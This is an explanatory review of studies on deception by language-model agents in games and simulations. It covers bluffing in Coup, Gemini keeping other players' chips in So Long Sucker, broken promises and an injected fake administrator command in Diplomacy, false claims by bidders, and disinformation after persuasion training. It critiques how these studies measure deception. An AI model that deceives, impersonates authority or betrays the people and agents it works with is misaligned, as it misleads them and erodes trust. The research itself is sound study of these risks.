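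The evidence comes from one model in one game, reported in a preprint from a five-day workshop, but it fits the form claim fairly well. The channel made little difference to how often agents attacked each other, but agents used it to make thousands of false statements, which they could not have made without it. These results don't settle the matter, because an attack isn't deceptive in itself. Comparing the amount of deception with and without the channel would require knowing how many attacks surprised the victim.

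### Bluffing in Coup with and without discussion

In the card game Coup, players can deceive each other through their moves. Each player holds two hidden character cards, and each character allows a certain action. Players may claim a character they don't have. If an opponent challenges a false claim, the bluffer loses a card, but if the claim is true, the challenger loses one. The last player with a card wins.

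Imran ran 53 games between six models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and published the results on a personal website, without peer review. In some games, the models could add public comments to their moves, while in the others they could only claim characters and make challenges. A researcher can count false claims in both conditions, so this is one of the few studies whose measure of deception still works when discussion is off.

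Discussion had no clear effect on how often models bluffed, and the trend varied by model. Bluffs were 7.4% more likely to succeed without discussion, and Imran suggests that public comments may have affected how well the models judged risk. These results go against the idea that a chat channel makes agents more deceptive. But Imran gives no margins of error, and the number of games is small for six models and two conditions. Imran also interprets the length of the games in two conflicting ways, first as a sign that discussion reduced aggression and later as a sign that silent players were more cautious.

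Talk can make a bluff more visible without changing its purpose. In one example, a Gemini model faced an assassination that only a card called the Contessa could block. It didn't have the card, but it reasoned in its private notes that the attacker was unlikely to risk a challenge, so it should claim the Contessa anyway. It then added a public comment that it had a Contessa and that the attacker would not get rid of it so easily. The comment was a second false claim, but it was part of the same bluff. Without discussion, the model could still have claimed the card for the same reason.

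### So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is a game for four players, each of whom starts with chips of their own colour. The last player left wins, so any alliance must eventually end. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), a mathematical study of the endgame, Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed the game in 1950, partly to express the view that people are inherently selfish.

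The best-known account of language models playing the game is a forum post, also called *So Long Sucker*, that was not peer-reviewed. It describes 162 games from January 2026 between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Gemini repeatedly offered to look after other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and later kept them. The post reports that GPT-OSS won 67% of short games, in which each player had three chips, and Gemini won 9%. In long games, with seven chips per player, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%. The author concludes that the more deceptive model gains the advantage as the game becomes more complex.

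The post doesn't mention that some of the games were silent. Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a web page from the same project, lists results for both versions:

| Share of games won | Gemini | GPT-OSS | Kimi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chips, silent | 9.3% | 67.4% | 4.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 chips, talking | 34.9% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 7 chips, silent | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 7 chips, talking | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

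The post's figures for short games match the silent row and its figures for long games match the talking row, so the comparison changes both the length of the game and the channel. Gemini also improved from 9.3% to 70% in silence, so most of its advantage in long games doesn't seem to depend on talking. A chart on Apart Research's page repeats the mistake by labelling all of the post's figures as results of talking games.

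Talking did help Gemini in short games. The percentages are consistent with 4 wins in 43 silent games and 15 wins in 43 games with messages, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. For long games, they are consistent with 7 wins in 10 silent games and 9 wins in 10 games with messages, a difference too small to mean much. A later page from the project, *SLS-Bench v1*, calls its rankings "directionally interesting but not rigorous" because the models did not all face the same opponents under the same conditions.

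None of this shows that talking made Gemini more deceptive, because it could win more often without deceiving more often. The project counted 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. In one, a model planned to eliminate Yellow while publicly proposing an alliance with it. The same count can't be made in silent games, which have no public messages. The count may also contain errors, since Apart Research attributes nine of the contradictions to GPT-OSS, a model it says never used the private notes. Models in silent games could still cooperate for a while and then stop, but nobody seems to have counted how often they turned on an ally.

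A reader of the forum post objected that a game can require betrayal without requiring deception, because players could openly agree to cooperate for now, with a stated chance of betrayal later. Another reader found that Kimi kept losing track of who had which chips, so Gemini may have won partly because its opponents were weak. The project's follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports that people won 88.4% of their games against the models.

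The alliance bank also disappeared in 16 games where four copies of Gemini played each other. The copies agreed to take turns fairly and won about equally often. The channel was open and the rules were the same, so a channel and a strong conflict of interest were not enough to produce this trick. The post suggests that Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return. Another possible explanation is that the trick works only on opponents that believe it, as in Crawford's model of lying to a mixed group of listeners.

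### Language models playing Diplomacy

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. In their main test, the tested model played France against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Each model played 20 games and received a score that combined how long it survived, how many supply centers it held and how early it won.

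Duffy and colleagues repeated this test without negotiation for the two strongest models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 (p = 0.021), but with messages it scored only 0.65 more (p = 0.79). They had noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it was winning, and they suggest that negotiated obligations made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, the channel restrained o3, which is the opposite of what the channel explanation predicts.

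The evidence for this is weak. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the gap without talking and 2.4 for the gap with talking. The difference between the two gaps, 2.45 points, is therefore smaller than its standard error of about 2.7. Even if the gap did narrow, the reason may be that Kimi-K2 benefited more from talking.

Duffy and colleagues measured broken promises only in games with negotiation. They used GPT-4o to identify promises in eight games from each of four models and check them against the next orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

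Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues report that untrained models rarely order support and often get it wrong when they do. A model that promises support but writes an invalid order may appear to have broken its promise. Promises of neutrality are easier to keep because they mostly require doing nothing. The judge also wasn't very reliable. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of it agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

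In another of their experiments, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one phase of negotiation to win them over. In some trials, Turkey could insert a fake command from the administrator telling the recipient to obey. This worked 31% of the time. Players can also deceive through orders, such as by feinting with an army, but no order could have impersonated the administrator. The message channel therefore made a new kind of deception possible, although Turkey used it only because the researchers had supplied the command.

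Duffy and colleagues tested the same models in a suitable game with and without messages, but their measure of deception worked only when there were messages. They did not count betrayals in the silent games.

### What a fair comparison would measure

The lie rate is zero by definition when the channel is off. By this measure, opening the channel in the sustainability game would raise the lie rate from 0% to 44%, while attacks per run rose by only a few percent. A fair test needs a measure that works the same way whether or not the agents talk.

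One option is to count betrayals, meaning attacks on an established ally. In Diplomacy, two players might count as allies if they have not attacked each other for three turns and at least one has supported the other's units. Suppose that 100 silent games contain 50 such alliances and 20 betrayals, while 100 games with messages contain 150 alliances and 45 betrayals. Betrayals would have more than doubled because the channel created more alliances, but the share of alliances ending in betrayal would have fallen from 40% to 30%. A study should therefore report both figures.

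This measure is biased too, because players who can talk may form an alliance without supporting each other's units, and a definition based only on moves would miss it. An attack on an ally also isn't deceptive if the ally expected it.

Researchers could therefore ask the victims what they expected. Mirakhor (2026) did this with AmongUs-X, a test based on *Among Us*, a game in which some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them. Across 21 model families and more than 8,700 games, Mirakhor asked agents for their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, to distinguish models that deceive from models that win in other ways. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the same game, also treats deception as an action that changes other agents' beliefs and votes. Under both approaches, an agent can deceive without saying anything false.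 Language models are convenient to question because researchers can ask a copy of an agent and then discard it, which leaves the game unaffected.

Suppose Germany thinks there is a 30% chance that France will attack next turn. France then supports a German unit, and Germany lowers its estimate to 10%. If France attacks, the error in Germany's estimate has grown from 0.7 to 0.9. Now suppose France can also promise peace, and the promise lowers Germany's estimate to 5%, for an error of 0.95. On this measure, the support order misled Germany by 0.20 and the promise added 0.05. A lie count would include only the promise. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of belief misalignment uses the same idea, but they applied it only to conversations.

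A single surprise doesn't show that Germany was deceived. If France attacks in one out of ten such positions and Germany always estimates 10%, Germany's estimates are right on average, even though every attack surprises it. Researchers should look for a consistent gap between estimates and outcomes, such as victims estimating a 10% chance of attack when attacks happen 30% of the time. To show that the support order caused the gap, they could replay the position without that order and ask Germany for a new estimate.

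The same measure would detect deception by omission. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a war in which each sees only part of the map. They announced 48% of their missile launches but tended not to mention that they were building a missile silo, a pattern the study calls "false calm". The opponent might be just as unaware of the silo in a silent version of the game, in which case the misleading messages would have added nothing to its ignorance.

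Intentions are harder to compare, but agents can write down a private plan with or without a message channel. *When Agents Lie* (2026) has three models write one before they make a public announcement and then act. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the deviations from the announcement were already in the private plan, so they were not changes of mind. In a silent game, agents could skip the announcement but still write the plan. Raters who didn't know whether the agent could talk would then look for moves it chose to mislead. However, asking for a secret plan may itself encourage scheming, and the plan may leave out what determined the move.

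Because random numbers alone changed how Mistral played, a study should compare the silent and talking conditions with a third, in which agents receive irrelevant text about as long as real messages. The prompts should otherwise be identical, and every agent should face the same opponents. *SLS-Bench v1* describes similar plans for a new version of the So Long Sucker test. Each model would play at least 20 games per setup against the same three opponents, with silent and talking games scored separately and broken deals counted.

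Talking also changes the course of a game, so after a few turns the silent and talking agents are in different positions. Duffy and colleagues save a position from the middle of a game and replay a single phase of it 30 to 120 times, which uses about one eightieth of the text that full games would require. Researchers could use this method to compare silent and talking agents from the same position. They could open the channel in half of the replays and measure how often France attacks and how often Germany fails to expect it. Germany should be misled more often when France can talk if talking increases deception, and about equally often in both halves if the channel only changes the form of deception.

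Such a test would need about 290 replays in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the betrayal rate from 20% to 30%. With 120 replays in each, the rate would have to rise to about 36% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

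## Language-model agents that can always talk, under more or less competition

Researchers can also keep the channel open and vary how much the agents' goals conflict. If conflict causes deception, competitors should mislead each other more than agents with a shared goal. In one simulation of four agents keeping a settlement alive, those with a shared goal made the most false statements, but many of these were probably mistakes.

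### Keeping a settlement alive

Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran this simulation with copies of GPT-5.4 in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the experiment in detail. The settlement starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and uses one of each per round, so it can't last all ten rounds without deliveries. The agents search four regions, and each sees only the region it is in. Every round, an agent writes a private plan and may send one public and one private message. It then moves, gathers something, makes a delivery or stays put.

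Each agent also has a one-sentence goal. Aligned agents try to keep the settlement alive, while competitive agents try to end with the most resources. The mixed groups contain two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one agent whose goal is to visit every region. Each type of group played 50 games.

| | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages labelled deceptive | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
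| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 turns | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Turns with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Turns with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |

Per turn (one agent's part in one round), aligned agents sent almost three times as many deceptive messages as competing agents, mainly because they sent twice as many messages overall. Shi calls this the rate per opportunity, but it counts only opportunities to speak, and aligned agents had many of those while having almost no reason to mislead anyone.

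### What counted as deceptive

Fixed rules compared each report with a record of what the sender had personally seen. A report counted as a fabrication if it described a region the sender had never visited, or a resource or event the sender had not observed there. The rules also flagged agents that denied seeing anything notable when they had, and agents that were vague about large amounts.

Suppose one agent finds five units of gold in the mines and tells a second agent, who has never been there. If the second agent passes this on, the rules label its message a fabrication, even though it is true. Shi defends this because the agent presents second-hand information as its own observation. As written, though, the rule would also apply to an agent that named its source. Aligned agents talk more and aim to keep the group well informed, so they probably pass on more news. Shi expects lower rates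 if messages were compared with the actual state of the world.

The rules checked reports but not promises. These figures would not count a competitor's broken promise, such as promising to deliver water and then keeping the water, so they may understate deception among competitors.

### Mistakes by agents with nothing to gain

In one of Shi's examples, from a smaller version of the model, an aligned agent starts in a forest that has no water but reports in the first round that it found three units there. The false report could only hurt the settlement the agent was trying to save. Shi attributes such messages to confabulation, a tendency to produce plausible statements without having the facts, though this is a hypothesis.

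Other results also point to error. Unplanned deception was about four times as common as planned deception in the aligned groups. The deception rate depended heavily on which of the four agents was speaking. In the aligned groups, it was 18% for the first agent and 39% for the fourth, although they had the same goal. This 21-point gap is about three times as large as the one between aligned and competitive groups. The agents started in different regions, which may have affected what they knew.

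In the aligned groups, fabrications rose from 15% of messages in the first round to 32% in the last. The increase was steeper among competitors, from 8% to 41%. Shi links both increases to the settlement's shrinking supplies, but acknowledges that other things also changed over the game. The increases could also reflect agents losing track of what they had seen, since their prompt summarised only the previous two rounds.

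Carelessness may not explain all of the aligned agents' deceptive messages, because 40% of their private messages were deceptive, compared with 25% of their public ones, and simple errors should be about equally common in both. The aligned agents also had a slight conflict of interest, because everyone's instructions said that survivors would be ranked by how much gold they held. Still, the 28.65% mostly measures unreliable reporting, so it can't show that agents deceive each other as readily when they share a goal as when they don't.

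### Competitors that kept quiet

The figures for planned deception seem to support the opposite conclusion, since they are five times as high for competitors as for aligned agents. Another language model judged whether each private plan showed an intention to deceive that the agent then acted on. An agent that planned to withhold something and sent no message also counted as deceptive.

Shi reports how many of the planned cases involved no deceptive message, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds.

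| Share of all turns | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deception with a deceptive message | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Planned deception without one | 2.9% | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Competition therefore made almost no difference to how often agents planned and sent a deceptive message, but it made them withhold information roughly eight times as often. Shi did not measure what the other agents believed, so it is unclear how often withholding information deceived them.

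The prompt may also have encouraged the withholding. Shi and colleagues write that no prompt referred to deception or strategy, but the thesis includes instructions to consider what is "in your interest to share or keep private" and to give a strategy that includes what the agent won't share. A competitor that lists what it will withhold is therefore partly just following instructions. The count also depends on how deception is classified, since another table in the thesis puts planned deception among competitors at 42.35%.

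### Six games with different rewards for defecting

In *When Agents Lie*, every agent had to announce a move before choosing one. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. The next table shows how often agents departed from their announced moves when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | Reward for defecting | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
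| Diner's Dilemma | An expensive meal always pays, because everyone splits the bill | 96.7% | 98.4% | 26.7% |
| Public Goods | Agents can keep their tokens and share what others contribute | 25.5% | 87.6% | 19.8% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | A larger catch pays unless the lake collapses | 74.2% | 10.2% | 53.8% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Refusing pays if someone else volunteers | 29.2% | 65.7% | 61.9% |
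| El Farol Bar | Going out pays if most of the others stay home | 49.3% | 98.6% | 36.6% |
| Weakest Link | None if the others keep their word, because the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Weakest Link rewards defection least, because an agent gains nothing by persuading others to work harder than it will. Its average rate of broken announcements was 13%, compared with 44% to 74% in the other games. Otherwise, the rates do not follow the incentives closely. Public Goods rewards free-riding quite strongly, but GPT and Claude broke fewer announcements there than in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the Tragedy of the Commons, GPT broke announcements seven times as often as Llama.

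The Diner's Dilemma shows why a broken announcement need not be selfish. Each agent gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one agent orders the expensive meal, that agent gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. These payoffs imply that ordering the expensive meal always raises an agent's score by 3.8 points and lowers each of the others' by 1.2. An agent therefore has a reason to announce "cheap", hoping that others will order cheaply, and then order the expensive meal itself.

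The GPT agents fit this pattern and all ended up with 2 points. The Llama agents broke their announcements just as often but averaged 2.99. They announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Shi's thesis describes the reverse, but an average of 2.99 is possible only if almost everyone orders the cheap meal. The agents had privately planned nearly all of these broken announcements, so even planning to break an announcement doesn't show that an agent was trying to exploit the others.

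The planning stage may also have affected how often agents planned false announcements. In an earlier experiment with the same six games, Shi's team wrote the announcements and let nine models decide whether to follow them. The models deviated 56.6% of the time, mostly without any sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Breaking a promise that somebody else wrote is hardly a lie, but the contrast suggests that agents plan false announcements more often when they are asked first what they will do and then what they will say.

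### Lies that disappeared while the conflict remained

The rate of broken announcements often changed over the ten rounds, even though the channel and the payoffs stayed the same. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second. In Public Goods, GPT and Claude agents started by breaking at least 97% of their announcements, and GPT agents were breaking 1% by the ninth round. Of the 18 combinations of model and game, the rate clearly rose only for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10% to over 33%.

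When Claude and GPT played the Diner's Dilemma together, about 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, they all announced that they would order the expensive meal, and did so. They competed just as hard throughout, but stopped lying about it. This makes sense if the agents had learned that nobody would believe them if they said they would order the cheap meal.

Llama behaved more like a credulous listener. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap meal about half the time, while the others almost always ordered the expensive one. *When Agents Lie* attributes this to Llama treating announcements as commitments. But Shi also reports that Claude's announcements became more honest over the game and that Llama's trust in Claude rose, although Llama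 kept losing. Llama may therefore have lost some of its points to opponents that were telling the truth.

### Bidders that learn from winning and losing

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that experience made agents more deceptive. Two language models compete for a contract, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chooses between them based only on what they say. In one scenario, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants.

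After a session of five rounds, a bidder reviewed the results and rewrote its strategy, which changed its instructions but not the underlying model. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the bidders' claims with their private profiles. The table averages the results for six models across 50 scenarios.

| | Deception not mentioned: before | Deception not mentioned: after | Deception allowed: before | Deception allowed: after |
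|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% | 7% | 41% |

In the table, the models made false claims in nearly nine out of ten sessions before they had won or lost anything, and experience made those claims more frequent. This supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ying and colleagues draw, which is that deception emerges spontaneously as agents improve themselves.

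It is also unclear whether competition caused the increase, because the experiment had no comparison group in which bidders revised their strategies without a rival. The client could not check any claim and was told to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A single bidder trying to satisfy this client would have had much the same reason to lie.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with the method. The "before" results match those from a version with one message per bidder. If each session has only one turn, the first two rows should be identical, but they are 88% and 48%. The two bidders' shares of contracts should also add up to 100%, because the client had to choose one of them, but in this version they add up to less than 20% for every model and to zero for one. The direction of the change may still be right, but the size of the increase in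 contracts won means little.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful, but also less honest:

- Sellers' deceptive marketing went up by 14.0%, while their sales grew by 6.3%.
- Election candidates spread 22.3% more disinformation and won 4.9% more of the vote.
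- Disinformation in social media posts rose by 188.6%, for only 7.5% more engagement.

These increases occurred even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models could communicate both before and after training, so the channel alone can't explain the change.

How much these numbers matter in practice depends on how common deception was at the start. An increase of 188.6% would turn a rate of 1% into 2.9%, or a rate of 20% into 58%. The starting rate cannot have been zero, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

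The reward for persuading an audience may be a more direct cause of deception than competition, which El and Zou blame. Even a company without rivals can sell more by exaggerating. Competition adds to the pressure to exaggerate if customers go to whichever seller makes the best claims, but it could also reduce deception if rivals expose each other's lies. Abdulhai and colleagues' house seller became less misleading when its reward changed, which also suggests that deception depends on the behaviour that training rewards.

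### Impostors and crewmates

Players in *Among Us* have opposed roles but use the same channel. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* describes 1,100 text-based games with four to eight copies of Llama 3.2, a much weaker model than most of those above. Impostors try to kill crewmates without being caught, while crewmates try to finish their tasks or identify the impostors. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players talk and then vote on whom to eject.

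Another language model, Gemini, classified nearly 35,000 utterances from these meetings. Proposals and requests, such as suggesting that everyone check a particular room, made up 99.3% of crewmates' utterances and 98.1% of impostors'. Statements of fact, including denials and alibis, made up 0.5% of crewmates' utterances and 1.7% of impostors'. Playing an impostor more than tripled the share of factual statements but changed little about how the agents talked overall.

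Gemini also sorted the utterances it labelled deceptive by type. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, accounted for 91.2% of them. An impostor might say, for example, that it had been near the storage room but hadn't really seen what happened. Outright falsehoods accounted for 2.2% and concealment for 0.7%, and most of the rest were incomplete or unclear.

This may reflect how Llama 3.2 talks more than how it deceives. An agent can hardly lie without stating something, and these agents rarely stated anything. The published categories also include three kinds of deception and one for unusable output, but none for honest speech. Equivocation was the most common category even for crewmates, who had little reason to mislead anyone. Gemini may have counted much innocent vagueness as deception.

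None of the types of deception predicted who won. Equivocation increased with the number of players ejected (correlation 0.57), which the study interprets as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, which give everyone more chances to equivocate.

### Permission, encouragement and prohibition

Agents may also deceive because their instructions suggest that they should. Ying and colleagues tested this by telling some bidders that they could misrepresent their abilities or costs if it helped them win. Among bidders with no experience, this permission raised the share of turns with a false claim from 48% to 67%, slightly more than the 15-percentage-point increase from experience alone. Permission had a similar effect in Bhandary and colleagues' sustainability game.

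Permission therefore matters, but both studies found a great deal of false talk without it. Still, a prompt isn't neutral just because it doesn't mention deception. In the bidding study, agents were instructed by default to persuade the client that they were the best choice according to the scenario's requirements. A bidder that can't meet those requirements would find that hard to do without lying. *When Agents Lie* told agents to make a strategic decision that would maximise their outcome, then asked separately what they would do and what they would say. An *Among Us* impostor doesn't need explicit permission either, because its role requires it to hide what it is doing.

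Ying and colleagues also gave some bidders advice before the bidders revised their strategies. In one version, the researchers told bidders not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. In another, they encouraged bidders to deceive and to put winning above ethics. These runs covered only three models and ten scenarios, and the bidders still had the original permission to deceive.

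The honesty advice reduced the share of turns with a false claim to about 40% for some models. But two of them, Gemini and Kimi, made more false claims per session, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7 without advice. Kimi's figure was almost the same, 5.5, when it was encouraged to deceive. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number under honesty advice as rhetorical effort, but their formula counts only deceptive claims. The advice seems to have concentrated the false claims in fewer turns without making the models honest.

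This resembles Abdulhai and colleagues' negotiation results, where telling models to be honest raised the deception score as much as telling them to lie. Drawing attention to honesty may make a model think more about deception. The measures may also reflect something other than deception, such as longer or more detailed messages that contain more claims to check.

A better test would vary both the instructions and the degree of conflict. Researchers could give agents in the settlement permission to lie, both when they shared a goal and when they competed. If permission increased false statements only among competitors, it would mainly be letting them act on an incentive they already had. If it increased false statements just as much among agents with a shared goal, the models would probably be treating it as a suggestion about how to behave.

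### Habits from human text

Language models are exposed to examples of deception before they play a game. They are trained to predict a huge amount of human writing, including sales pitches, negotiations, spy novels and discussions of game theory. In such writing, sellers exaggerate and negotiators hide what they would accept. A model trained on this text can produce the same tactics when a prompt casts it as a bidder, without having discovered that they work.

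The timing of deception in these studies fits this explanation. Ying and colleagues' bidders made false claims before they had any feedback. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, Claude broke nearly every announcement in the first round, before it had seen how anyone else behaved. When one bidder had to assess its own behaviour, it called its misleading statements bluffing, "a standard and expected practice" in bargaining. The agents may also have learned from humans to deceive more often in private messages. Shi suggests the models have absorbed the idea that people are more accountable for what they say in public.

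But a model could also lie in the first round because it has read the rules and worked out that lying would benefit it. This takes little reasoning in the Diner's Dilemma, but the explanation is less convincing for Weakest Link, where misleading the others brings no gain. GPT still broke 57% of its first-round announcements in that game, and Llama broke 72%. These agents may have been following a habit, or they may have announced high effort and then cut back because they didn't trust the others to keep their word.

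To test whether models lie out of habit or because they reason from the incentives, researchers could change the game's story but keep its payoffs. The Diner's Dilemma is well known, and published descriptions of it explain why people order the expensive meal. If models lied much less in an unfamiliar game with the same payoffs, the familiar story would probably be prompting some of the lies. If they lied just as often, they would more likely be reasoning from the incentives.

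Developers usually train models further to be helpful and honest, which also changes these habits. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that this training discourages outright falsehoods more than evasion. That might explain why Llama 3.2 was so vague, but the study didn't test a version of the model without the training.

Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators, which learned without human text, couldn't lie because their symbols never acquired meaning. Language models start with words that others already understand and many examples of people using them to mislead. They didn't have to learn deception from the games, though a game can make it more or less common, as it did for the bidders and for Claude.
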